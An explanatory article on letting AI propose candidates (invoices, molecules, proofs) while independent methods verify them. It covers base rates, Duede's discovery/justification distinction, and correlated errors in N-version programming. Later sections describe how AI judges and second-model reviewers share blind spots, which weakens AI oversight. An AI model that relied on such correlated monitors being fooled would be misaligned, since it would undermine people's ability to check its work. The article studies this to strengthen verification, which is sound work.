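# Using AI to search and independent traditional methods to check its findings

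## What does it mean to let AI search and something else check?

Letting AI search and something else check divides an investigation into two steps. First, an AI system goes through a collection too large for people to examine (molecules, possible proofs, source code, ledgers, leaked documents) and picks out a few items that may deserve attention. People then test those items by a method that does not rely on the AI, such as a laboratory measurement, a program that verifies a proof step by step, or a letter from a bank. The AI can often be wrong, but the investigators accept only the findings that pass the test.

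Letting AI search and something else check makes sense because many things are far easier to recognise than to find. Finding the combination of a lock can take hours, but trying it takes a second. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei builds on this to propose that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, says that where an easy and exact check exists, the main difficulty is coming up with candidates. Everywhere else, including for most scientific hypotheses, the hard part is establishing that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

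### From 10,000 invoices to a phone call

Suppose a company received 10,000 invoices last year, and its finance department suspects that some are fakes that criminals sent in the name of a real supplier, listing their own bank account. This kind of fraud is common. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), counts 305,033 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with about $55.5 billion exposed to loss.

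The 10,000 invoices are the space to search. Someone chose which invoices to include, and if one branch office keeps separate books that were left out, no AI will find the false invoices there. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) treats this preliminary work as a separate stage. It describes how AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication, are produced in stages, from formulating the problem through search and verification to writing up the result for human readers.

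In the search stage, the AI reads all the invoices and flags 100 of them for reasons such as a changed bank account or an out-of-sequence invoice number. Each flagged invoice is a candidate, an item that nobody has checked. It is not yet a finding, which would be a claim about the world, such as that this supplier never sent this invoice.

The next step is selection. The department has time for 80 phone calls, so someone takes the 80 largest amounts and leaves 20 for later. This can lose valid findings. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses the same problem in science, where AI can produce proposed solutions faster than experts can review them. It sets two conflicting aims, which are to keep the rare valid solutions, since discarding one may mean losing an important discovery, and to spend as little expert time as possible on the invalid ones.

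To check, an employee calls the supplier and asks whether it issued the invoice and which account it wants the money sent to. The source of the phone number matters because a forger who can change the bank details can also change the phone number, and then whoever answers will confirm everything. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page therefore tells companies to look the number up themselves, and IC3's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* recommends calling the business's main line. If the number comes from an old contract or a directory, the call can serve as an independent check, meaning a test whose errors do not depend on the errors of the AI that proposed the candidate.

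The 80 calls end in one of three ways. Suppliers disown 30 invoices, and the department accepts those candidates. Suppliers stand by 44, and the department rejects those candidates. There is no verdict on the remaining 6, because nobody picks up or the person who does cannot say. These 6 should stay separate from the 44 rejections. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stop asking large language models to verify large language*, argues for keeping "unresolved" as a separate label from "verified" and "rejected", so that no candidate is accepted because evidence is missing and someone has a list of cases to go back to.

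Auditors have long worked this way, using letters. *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires the auditor to choose the items, send each request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor asks the sender to resend it directly. If none comes, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence, such as shipping documents. The standard is stricter than the invented company's method because it doesn't count an oral answer alone as a response, so all 74 of the department's answers would need written support.

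### Counting what the search got right

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 invoices are false. Nobody at the company knows this number, but we can use it to score the AI.

| | False invoices | Genuine invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI did not flag | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of true items in the space before anyone searches it. "True item" is the standard term for whatever the search is meant to find, so a false invoice is a true item. Here, 50 of the 10,000 invoices are false, so the base rate is 0.5%. An employee who picked 100 invoices at random and phoned about each would find an average of 0.5 false invoices.

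The 60 genuine invoices that the AI flagged are false positives, which are wrong candidates that the AI or the check accepts. Precision is the share of reported items that are true, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of all true items that the search reported, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

Of the 40 forgeries that the AI flagged, 6 were among the 20 invoices that nobody got round to phoning about, and 4 belonged to suppliers who gave no answer. Suppliers disowned the other 30. A supplier could also disown a genuine invoice by mistake, for example if a temp looks in the wrong ledger. If none did, the final list has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. The calls removed every false positive but could not recover any of the 10 forgeries that the AI missed, because a check only takes items off the list. The company can also work out the AI's precision on the invoices it phoned about. It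 can't work out recall or the base rate, because it doesn't know how many forgeries are among the 9,900 invoices that nobody asked about.

The forum post contains a small real example of how much precision and recall can differ. Its author built a rule-based program that scored citations by the age of the source, the web domain and certain telltale words, and ran it on a mix of genuine and fabricated citations. The program rejected 19 citations, all of them fabricated, so its precision was 1.00. But the run contained about 52 fabrications, so recall was 0.37. The author wrote the fakes by hand and presents the exercise as a proof of mechanism, which seems appropriate.

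Precision also depends on how common false invoices are, which the AI doesn't control. Suppose 5 of the 10,000 invoices are false instead of 50, and the AI is exactly as good as before. It catches 4 of the 5 and still flags about 60 genuine ones, so precision drops from 40% to about 6%. The precision of a check with a fixed error rate falls in the same way when the items it is meant to find become rarer. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that generate candidates, verify them and retrain on whatever they accepted. It describes a "contamination trap", in which new true discoveries get rarer as the easy ones run out, and a false-positive rate that used to be harmless can begin to admit wrong items faster than right ones.

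### What counts as a traditional check

A method of checking is "traditional" here if its verdict does not depend on the AI's opinion, even if it uses computers. There are several such methods.

One kind of independent check is physical measurement, such as when a chemist makes the molecule and tests whether it kills the bacterium. Another is running a program to see whether it crashes. The forum post lists simpler checks, such as whether a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) resolves and whether a quoted passage appears in the cited document. Asking a language model such questions only adds uncertainty.

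A third way is to check original documents, provided they are the actual originals, such as the signed contract or the account as shown on the bank's own website. A fourth is to ask an outside witness, such as the supplier, by phone. The PCAOB holds that evidence from a knowledgeable external source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

Expert judgement also counts as a check, but only if the expert forms it without the AI. A buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years can give an independent opinion on a suspect invoice if it arrives unmarked in a stack of ordinary ones. If the invoice arrives with a red flag and a reason attached, the answer the buyer has already seen will influence their own judgement, an effect called anchoring.

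### Two designs that look similar

Checking an AI's finding independently requires evidence from outside its answer, so having a person read over the answer is not enough. Suppose an AI writes in a note on invoice 4,117 that the bank account changed in March and that the wording differs from earlier invoices. An employee finds the note convincing and blocks the payment without anyone contacting the supplier. If the AI misread the account number, the employee will be wrong too. Reading over an answer does catch contradictions and bad reasoning, but it takes more effort as the work gets longer. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), on AI agents that carry out physics analyses, warns that verifying a complex workflow can become as hard as writing it by hand.

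The other arrangement that can be mistaken for this method is having a second AI grade the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this as a default tool of AI oversight today. It is appealing because a second model could go through the 100 flagged invoices in minutes. But the search and the check can then make a shared error, a mistake that both make for a common reason. Language models can share training data and training methods, so they can also share blind spots.

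In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of prompt each, picked the better of two answers in 1,133 cases where the right choice was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both judges err on exactly the same cases. By the standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

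Stronger models were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. Three leading models from three different companies each chose correctly in 91 to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing a second AI from another company therefore does little to make the errors independent. Pairing a strong model with a weak one reduced the error correlation to 0.07. These figures come from choosing between pairs of answers and may not apply to invoices.

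Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answers doesn't seem to help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also tested probes, small classifiers that read this activity, across 15 models. Agreement on false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of those claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

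A second model can still help decide which 80 of the 100 invoices to phone about. That is part of the search, so someone still has to make the phone calls to check those invoices.

### Three kinds of claim

How much a check can settle depends on what the AI has claimed. "Invoice 4,117 is false" is a claim that a certain thing exists, and one good instance is enough to confirm a claim of that kind. In the 1840s astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. After that, it no longer mattered much whether the calculation was sound. A failed search is less informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns to explain that not seeing one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

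One more forgery would disprove the claim "There are no other false invoices", but no single invoice can prove it. Popper's stock example is "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly said that testing software can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite, because one can try them all. The company could in principle phone about all 10,000 invoices, but then it would not need the AI.

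Auditors can sometimes find debts missing from a company's books by asking suppliers a more open question. Instead of asking "do we owe you this amount?", they can send a form with the balance left blank for the supplier to fill in. This works only for the suppliers they think to ask.

"This supplier will go bankrupt within a year" is a prediction, so the company can't confirm it with a phone call. It may have to decide about next month's order long before it learns whether the prediction was right. Some scientific work has the same problem. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* notes that the correctness of a physics analysis can often be judged only in hindsight.

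A single AI report can claim that item 4,117 is false, that the rest are clean, and that the forger will try again by June. One phone call confirms the first claim but doesn't test the other two, though it is natural to trust them more afterwards.

In laboratory science, the usual check is an assay, a measurement on the actual substance or organism. Mathematicians use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies each step of a formal proof, or have other mathematicians work through the argument. Security researchers confirm a software flaw with a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the flaw when run. Auditors write to the bank or customer and have the reply sent directly to them. Journalists consult the original document and a second human source with firsthand knowledge.

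## If a finding is checked, does it matter how the AI reached it?

A chemist who has seen a molecule kill a bacterium in a dish doesn't need to know why an AI picked that molecule out of millions. Similarly, the AI's reasons for flagging a false invoice no longer seem to matter once the supplier says it never issued the invoice.

A distinction from the philosophy of science explains why. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated how someone comes upon an idea, which he called the context of discovery, from the reasons for believing it, which he called the context of justification. Karl Popper drew much the same distinction and held that the theory of knowledge is concerned only with justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Nobody treats the daydream as evidence for or against that structure.

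### Duede's argument

Duede (2022) applies this distinction to neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights until their outputs fit the examples. Anyone can print out a trained network's weights, but the printout doesn't show what rule leads from input to output. Philosophers call this opacity, and several had argued that it makes claims based on such networks hard to justify.

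For Duede, whether a network's opacity matters depends on what scientists do with its output. Opacity is a problem if they treat the output as the finding itself, because the reasons for the finding then lie inside the network, where nobody can examine them. The only support left is the network's track record. A good record is some evidence, but Duede holds that most disciplines demand more before they accept a claim.

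If the scientists use the output only to decide where to look, they need much less evidence, because a hint that does better than chance can be worth following up. They then form a hypothesis and justify it "by means distinct from those used to produce it". The network's inner workings are not among the reasons for believing the hypothesis, so the justification is no weaker because nobody understands them.

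A single system can have both uses. The finance department needs to know how good the AI's reasons for flagging an invoice were if it blocks the payment because of the flag, but not if it phones the supplier to check first.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's main example is about knots in mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop, as long as one doesn't cut it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

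Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole-number algebraic invariant, from about a dozen geometric invariants. On knots outside its training data, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The signature was therefore probably related to the geometric invariants, but the network gave no formula for the relationship.

The team then used attribution, which here meant measuring how much small changes in each input affected the network's error. Three inputs stood out: the two parts of a complex number μ (the meridional translation) and a real number λ (the longitudinal translation). A new network given only these three inputs did just as well.

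From there the mathematicians took over. They combined the three numbers into one quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and saw that the signature was roughly half the slope. Their first conjecture was that the difference stays within a limit set by the knot's volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is its volume in the relevant geometry, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 unusual knots in order to break it, and some of them did. The revised version brings in another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius inj(K):

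|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The team proved this for every hyperbolic knot, meaning every knot with this kind of geometry, which most knots have. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem holds even though the network got more than a fifth of its test knots wrong.

Duede argues that the network's opacity didn't matter, even if attribution counts as looking inside it, because attribution only saved computing time. The team could have tried different subsets of the inputs and kept the ones that predicted best. With twelve inputs, there are only 220 ways to choose three.

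In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) doubts that the knot project needed a neural network. He divides the work into eleven steps, finds machine learning in only two of them, and thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. If he is right, the AI deserves less credit, but Duede's argument is stronger, because a different search could have led to the same theorem and proof.

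### A prediction about earthquakes

Duede's second example is a 2018 project on aftershocks, led by Phoebe DeVries. According to *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019), the team divided the areas around 199 large earthquakes into cells. A network then predicted which cells would have aftershocks, using 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock.

The team scored the predictions by the chance that a cell with aftershocks ranks above a cell without them, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The network scored 0.85, and the usual measure, Coulomb stress, scored 0.583. The team found that a few simple stress measures, such as the maximum shear stress, explained most of the network's result. In Duede's view, the network's result was good reason for seismologists to consider building these known quantities into their theory, and this time nobody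 had used attribution.

Later work weakened this example. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched the score of 0.85 with a formula that has two adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. They also pointed out that largely the same team had published scores of about 0.85 for the same simple stress measures in 2017. That was a year before the network paper, so the network can hardly have led anyone to those measures.

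The stress measures have better support. Mignan suggested that Coulomb stress might do equally well under a different assumption about how much stress the main earthquake relieves, though he called this speculation. Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, then calculated Coulomb stress more realistically, using 289 reconstructions of how faults had slipped, and the simple measures still did better than Coulomb stress. The claim about stress is therefore supported without the network, which fits Duede's argument but leaves him no discovery to credit to the network.

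The same network would have been a poor source of findings. Of the cells it gave at least a 50% chance of aftershocks, only 5.4% had any. Such low precision may do no harm when a seismologist wants a hint about which stress measures to study, but an emergency planner who used the map as a forecast would send crews to the wrong place more than nine times out of ten.

### When the proof is too long to read

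People wrote and read the proof of the knot theorem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) considers a proof too long for that, the proof of the four colour theorem. According to this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all. Duede and Davey argue that this gave real mathematical knowledge, because the program's authors understood each step and would have done the same by hand.

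Suppose an opaque network that had never made a mistake approved all 1,834 cases instead. Mathematicians would have strong grounds for believing the theorem, but no proof. If the network flagged one case as needing a fifth colour, and someone confirmed this by hand, they would know the theorem was false.

An opaque AI can also write a complete formal proof, which a proof checker can then check. Duede and Davey say that if people understand how the checker works, its approval gives them knowledge of the theorem, even if nobody can read the proof or explain how the AI found it. If the AI's output is only a claim that it has a proof, people must again rely on its track record. Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could work outside mathematics.

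### Outputs that nobody tests one by one

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) is about generative models, which produce whole structures such as molecules or weather maps. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce detail with no counterpart in reality. Rathkopf thinks this is unavoidable because no training data can cover the enormous range of possible outputs.

A follower of Duede could reply that hallucinations do little harm because scientists test the outputs afterwards. Rathkopf answers that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists use theory, past performance and validation to judge when an output is good enough to build on. His two main cases are systems whose outputs people can use without testing each one.

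The first is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules they interact with. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but AlphaFold 3 may give them a neat, compact one anyway. To counter this, it generates many candidate structures and ranks them. One part of the network, trained against structures from experiments, estimates each candidate's error. The ranking also penalises structures in which atoms overlap and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, because shapeless stretches tend to be loose.

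The top structure comes with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom. The developers tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores matched the stretches with no fixed shape. A biologist can therefore build on the high-scoring parts and be wary of the rest.

A confidence score comes from the same network as the structure, so it is not an independent check. The independent evidence comes from the developers' tests, which covered other proteins. The finance department could similarly phone 500 suppliers once, establish that the AI's most confident flags are right 98% of the time, and from then on block those payments without phoning. That would save many calls, but the department would be assuming that each new invoice resembles the ones it had phoned about, which might not be true if a forger used a new method.

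Rathkopf's second case is SEEDS, a weather model. Small differences in today's weather grow quickly, so forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting points and look at how often, say, a storm appears. Each run takes a lot of computing power. SEEDS takes a few conventional runs and generates many more, typically for a total of 512. The developers acknowledge that they can't rule out that some of the generated maps are physically impossible, for example because they combine temperatures and pressures that cannot occur together.

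A few bad maps do little harm, because forecasters use the maps as a group. If 5 of the 512 maps show a storm that could not happen, they add about one percentage point to its apparent probability. If 100 maps show the same impossible storm, they add about 20 points. Rathkopf therefore requires that bad maps be neither too common nor too correlated. Even when the maps are sound, rain on 30 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of rain, so the developers corrected the output for bias and compared the resulting probabilities with weather data they had held back.

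Rathkopf concludes that we should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, including the ranking, the scores and the comparisons with past data, rather than the model alone. He adds that such a workflow requires mature knowledge of the subject. For example, the AlphaFold 3 team could reward loose structures only because biologists already knew that stretches of protein without a fixed shape are loose.

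This is a serious restriction, since people often want an AI's help where little is known. Rathkopf himself criticises filters that discard whatever looks unlike the training data, because they can discard discoveries too. A filter based on existing theory seems to have the same problem wherever the theory is wrong.

### Where the two views conflict

Duede and Rathkopf are mostly describing different uses of AI. Duede already accepts that opacity matters when people treat an output as the finding, and forecasters use SEEDS this way. Rathkopf's reply doesn't affect the knot theorem. Rathkopf also observes that AlphaFold got funding because its developers had good theoretical reasons to expect it to work. This doesn't count against Duede's view, because a reason to fund a search is only a reason to pursue it.

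Duede and Rathkopf disagree about whether an untested output can count as knowledge. Duede thinks a good track record usually isn't enough. Rathkopf agrees that a track record alone isn't enough, but he holds that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the person who holds it can't show that the process is reliable. On his view, a well-designed workflow would be enough.

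Weather forecasting supports Rathkopf's view, because people have to act on a forecast before anyone can check it. Duede's stricter standard seems better when a laboratory can test a claim in a week. A direct test can reveal errors nobody anticipated, while a filter's designers have to know roughly what errors to expect. A direct test also needs less theory, because a chemist can see that a molecule kills a bacterium without knowing how.

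### Deciding what to check

Duede says that an AI can guide scientists towards promising ideas, but not why they are justified in following it. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, try to fill this gap with a cost-benefit calculation:

worth of pursuing an idea = expected gain in knowledge − expected practical cost

Scientists who pursue an idea may accept it, reject it or reach no verdict. The expected gain is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the expected cost is calculated the same way. An AI can make an idea more worth pursuing by showing that it is plausible or by making it cheaper to investigate. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues apply this to AlphaFold, whose predictions some structural biologists call "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Biologists who treat the predictions as hypotheses,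 and who test AI-designed proteins in the laboratory, are using AI as Duede describes.

The AI's reliability affects how many checks each confirmed finding takes, even when it has no bearing on whether the finding is true. When 40% of the flagged invoices were forged, the finance department needed an average of 2.5 calls to find one forgery. When forgeries were rarer and only about 6% of the flagged invoices were forged, it needed 16. If each check were a month-long experiment instead of a phone call, the second search might not be worth running, although its confirmed findings would be just as sound.

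Knowing how the AI reached its candidates can reduce the work of checking them. If an employee notices that the AI flagged 30 suppliers only because their bank had merged with another, the department can call those suppliers last.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness". Because AI is so quick and easy to use, scientists may think some ideas are more worth pursuing than they are. That could affect which questions they study, especially as developers build systems that suggest research questions. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes this shift.

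## How independent must the check be?

A check can use different equipment and people from the search and still make the same mistakes. Its independence depends on whether it goes wrong on the same items as the search. The ideal is what statisticians call conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a finding is true, knowing the AI's verdict doesn't help us predict the check's.

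The words "once we know" are there because two good methods should agree most of the time. If an AI picks out molecules that may kill a bacterium, an assay will confirm flagged molecules more often than unflagged ones, because more of them work. To look for shared errors, we have to set the working molecules aside. Among the molecules that do nothing, the assay should wrongly pass the flagged ones no more often than the rest:

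P(check passes | false item, AI flagged it) = P(check passes | false item)

The same should hold among the true items.

### Ten thousand molecules

Suppose a library contains 10,000 molecules, of which 100 work. The AI catches 80% of the working molecules and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which makes 80 true flags and 495 false ones. Its precision is 80 out of 575, or 14%. The assay passes 95% of working molecules and 2% of the others. If its errors are independent of the AI's, 76 true findings and about 10 false ones remain, and precision rises to 88%.

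Now suppose the assay measures light and some useless molecules glow. The AI learned from earlier results of the same assay, so it tends to flag molecules that glow. As a result, the assay passes 30% of the useless molecules the AI flags.

| | True items | False items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| AI flags | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flags that pass an independent check | 76 | about 10 | 88% |
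| Flags that pass a check fooled by the same features | 76 | about 149 | 34% |

The assay can have the same overall error rate in both cases. If it tested all 9,900 useless molecules, it might still pass only 198 (2%), but 149 of those would be among the 495 that the AI flagged. A laboratory that validated the assay on randomly chosen molecules would therefore find a 2% error rate and not notice the problem.

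The figure to ask for is the check's pass rate on the AI's false flags. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring it because good overall accuracy can hide a high pass rate. How low the rate must be depends on what share of the final findings the laboratory needs to be true. For 80% to be true, the assay can pass at most 19 of the 495 false flags, or about 4%. For half to be true, it can pass up to 15%. A better search allows a higher pass rate. If the AI had wrongly flagged only 99 molecules, the assay could pass 19% of them and 80% of the findings would still be true.

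*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula that connects this to the correlations between errors that researchers usually report:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the search and the check on false items, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 5% and 2%, the first term is 0.1%, which gives the 10 molecules of the independent case. A correlation of 0.46 raises the total to 1.5%, or 149 molecules. The total can't exceed 2%, because the search and the check can't both be wrong more often than the check alone is. At that limit, precision would be 28%.

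### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and assuming the output is right whenever they agree. Both methods depend on separately written programs failing independently.

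In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

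They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

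About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so the students had not picked up these faults from a common teacher. Knight and Leveson also didn't blame the requirements, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

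One suggested explanation for shared errors is that people stumble over the same difficult parts of a problem. Alternatively, testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. If so, a higher proportion of the errors left in tested candidates will be ones that the next test is also likely to miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

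Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains the points.

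Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs voting. But more than half of that 387 comes from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs would outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three members make.

Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed a mathematical explanation of why programs fail together when their authors never communicated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write software and AI systems that test it. Some cases are harder than others for everyone, so both error rates rise on the same cases:

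P(both wrong) = (average error rate of the search) × (average error rate of the check) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two error rates rise and fall together from case to case. Suppose half of the useless molecules are easy cases, on which the AI errs 1% of the time and the assay 0.4%. The other half are hard, with error rates of 9% and 3.6%. The averages are still 5% and 2%, but about 16 false molecules get through instead of 10, even if the AI and the assay have nothing in common.

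### What a search and a check can share

In that example, difficulty added about 6 false findings and the glowing molecules added about 139. Large numbers of shared errors usually have a more specific source than difficulty. Possible sources are the data, the instruments or software, the specification, and the people and their incentives.

If the search and the check use the same data, both repeat its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an AI worker and an AI judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. It concludes that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the worker didn't use.

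A shared instrument can have the same effect, as with the assay that measures light, and so can shared software. If a program that converts scanned invoices to text misreads an account number, both the AI and an employee who checks its work against the converted text instead of the paper will read the wrong number.

If the specification, the statement of what counts as correct, contains a mistake, every check that follows it will miss that mistake. In the coding-agent experiment, an ambiguous passage about measuring angles caused some of the failures. AI systems can also invent requirements. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote tests from a description of what each program should do, and their invented requirements caused the tests to accept only 19 to 42% of correct programs. When one model writes both a program and its tests, both may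 contain the same invented requirement, and the tests will then pass a program that doesn't do what its users asked for.

People who trained in the same way have similar blind spots, as the 27 students did. A person who reads the AI's answer before forming a view can also adopt its errors. A team whose funding depends on the number of discoveries has a reason to be lenient in both the search and the check, even if different members do each.

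IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, tries to prevent such problems by requiring technical, managerial and financial independence between the developer and the verifier. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model. He proposes measuring the independence of each pair directly:

coincident-failure ratio = (check's miss rate on the search's own errors) / (check's miss rate on errors from elsewhere)

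A ratio of 1 indicates independence. For the assay in which glowing molecules gave false results, the ratio is 30% / 2% = 15 if we take the 2% as its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. AI systems that build, defend and attack software may fail together if they have similar origins, but Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

### Asking a second language model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models for shared errors. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Models from the same company shared more errors, and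 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Other measurements support this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. In the formula for the 10,000 molecules, a correlation of 0.42 would let through 137 false findings and give a precision of 36%. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured that correlation on molecules.

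A panel of models does little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

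Some sentences are harder than others, so Kohli estimated each judge's error rate separately for easy, medium and hard items. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division. However, the answers counted as correct were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be cases where the models consistently read a sentence differently from most people. This objection is weaker for questions with firmer answers, such as those on Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). There, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

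The problem extends to code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from a single model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to accept, where a second opinion would be most useful.

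Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models judge whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and found that the models' errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in programming tasks. This isn't enough to show independence, since some overlap arises by chance. If two independent judges are each wrong on a quarter of the items, both will be wrong on 14% of the items that at least one gets wrong. The findings do suggest that the amount of shared error depends a lot on the task.

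Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When the model that had written the material and a different model each reviewed it once, they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The different model may have been a better reviewer, because two reviews by it did about as well as the mixed pair. The experiment was small, and even the mixed pair missed over 40% of the errors.

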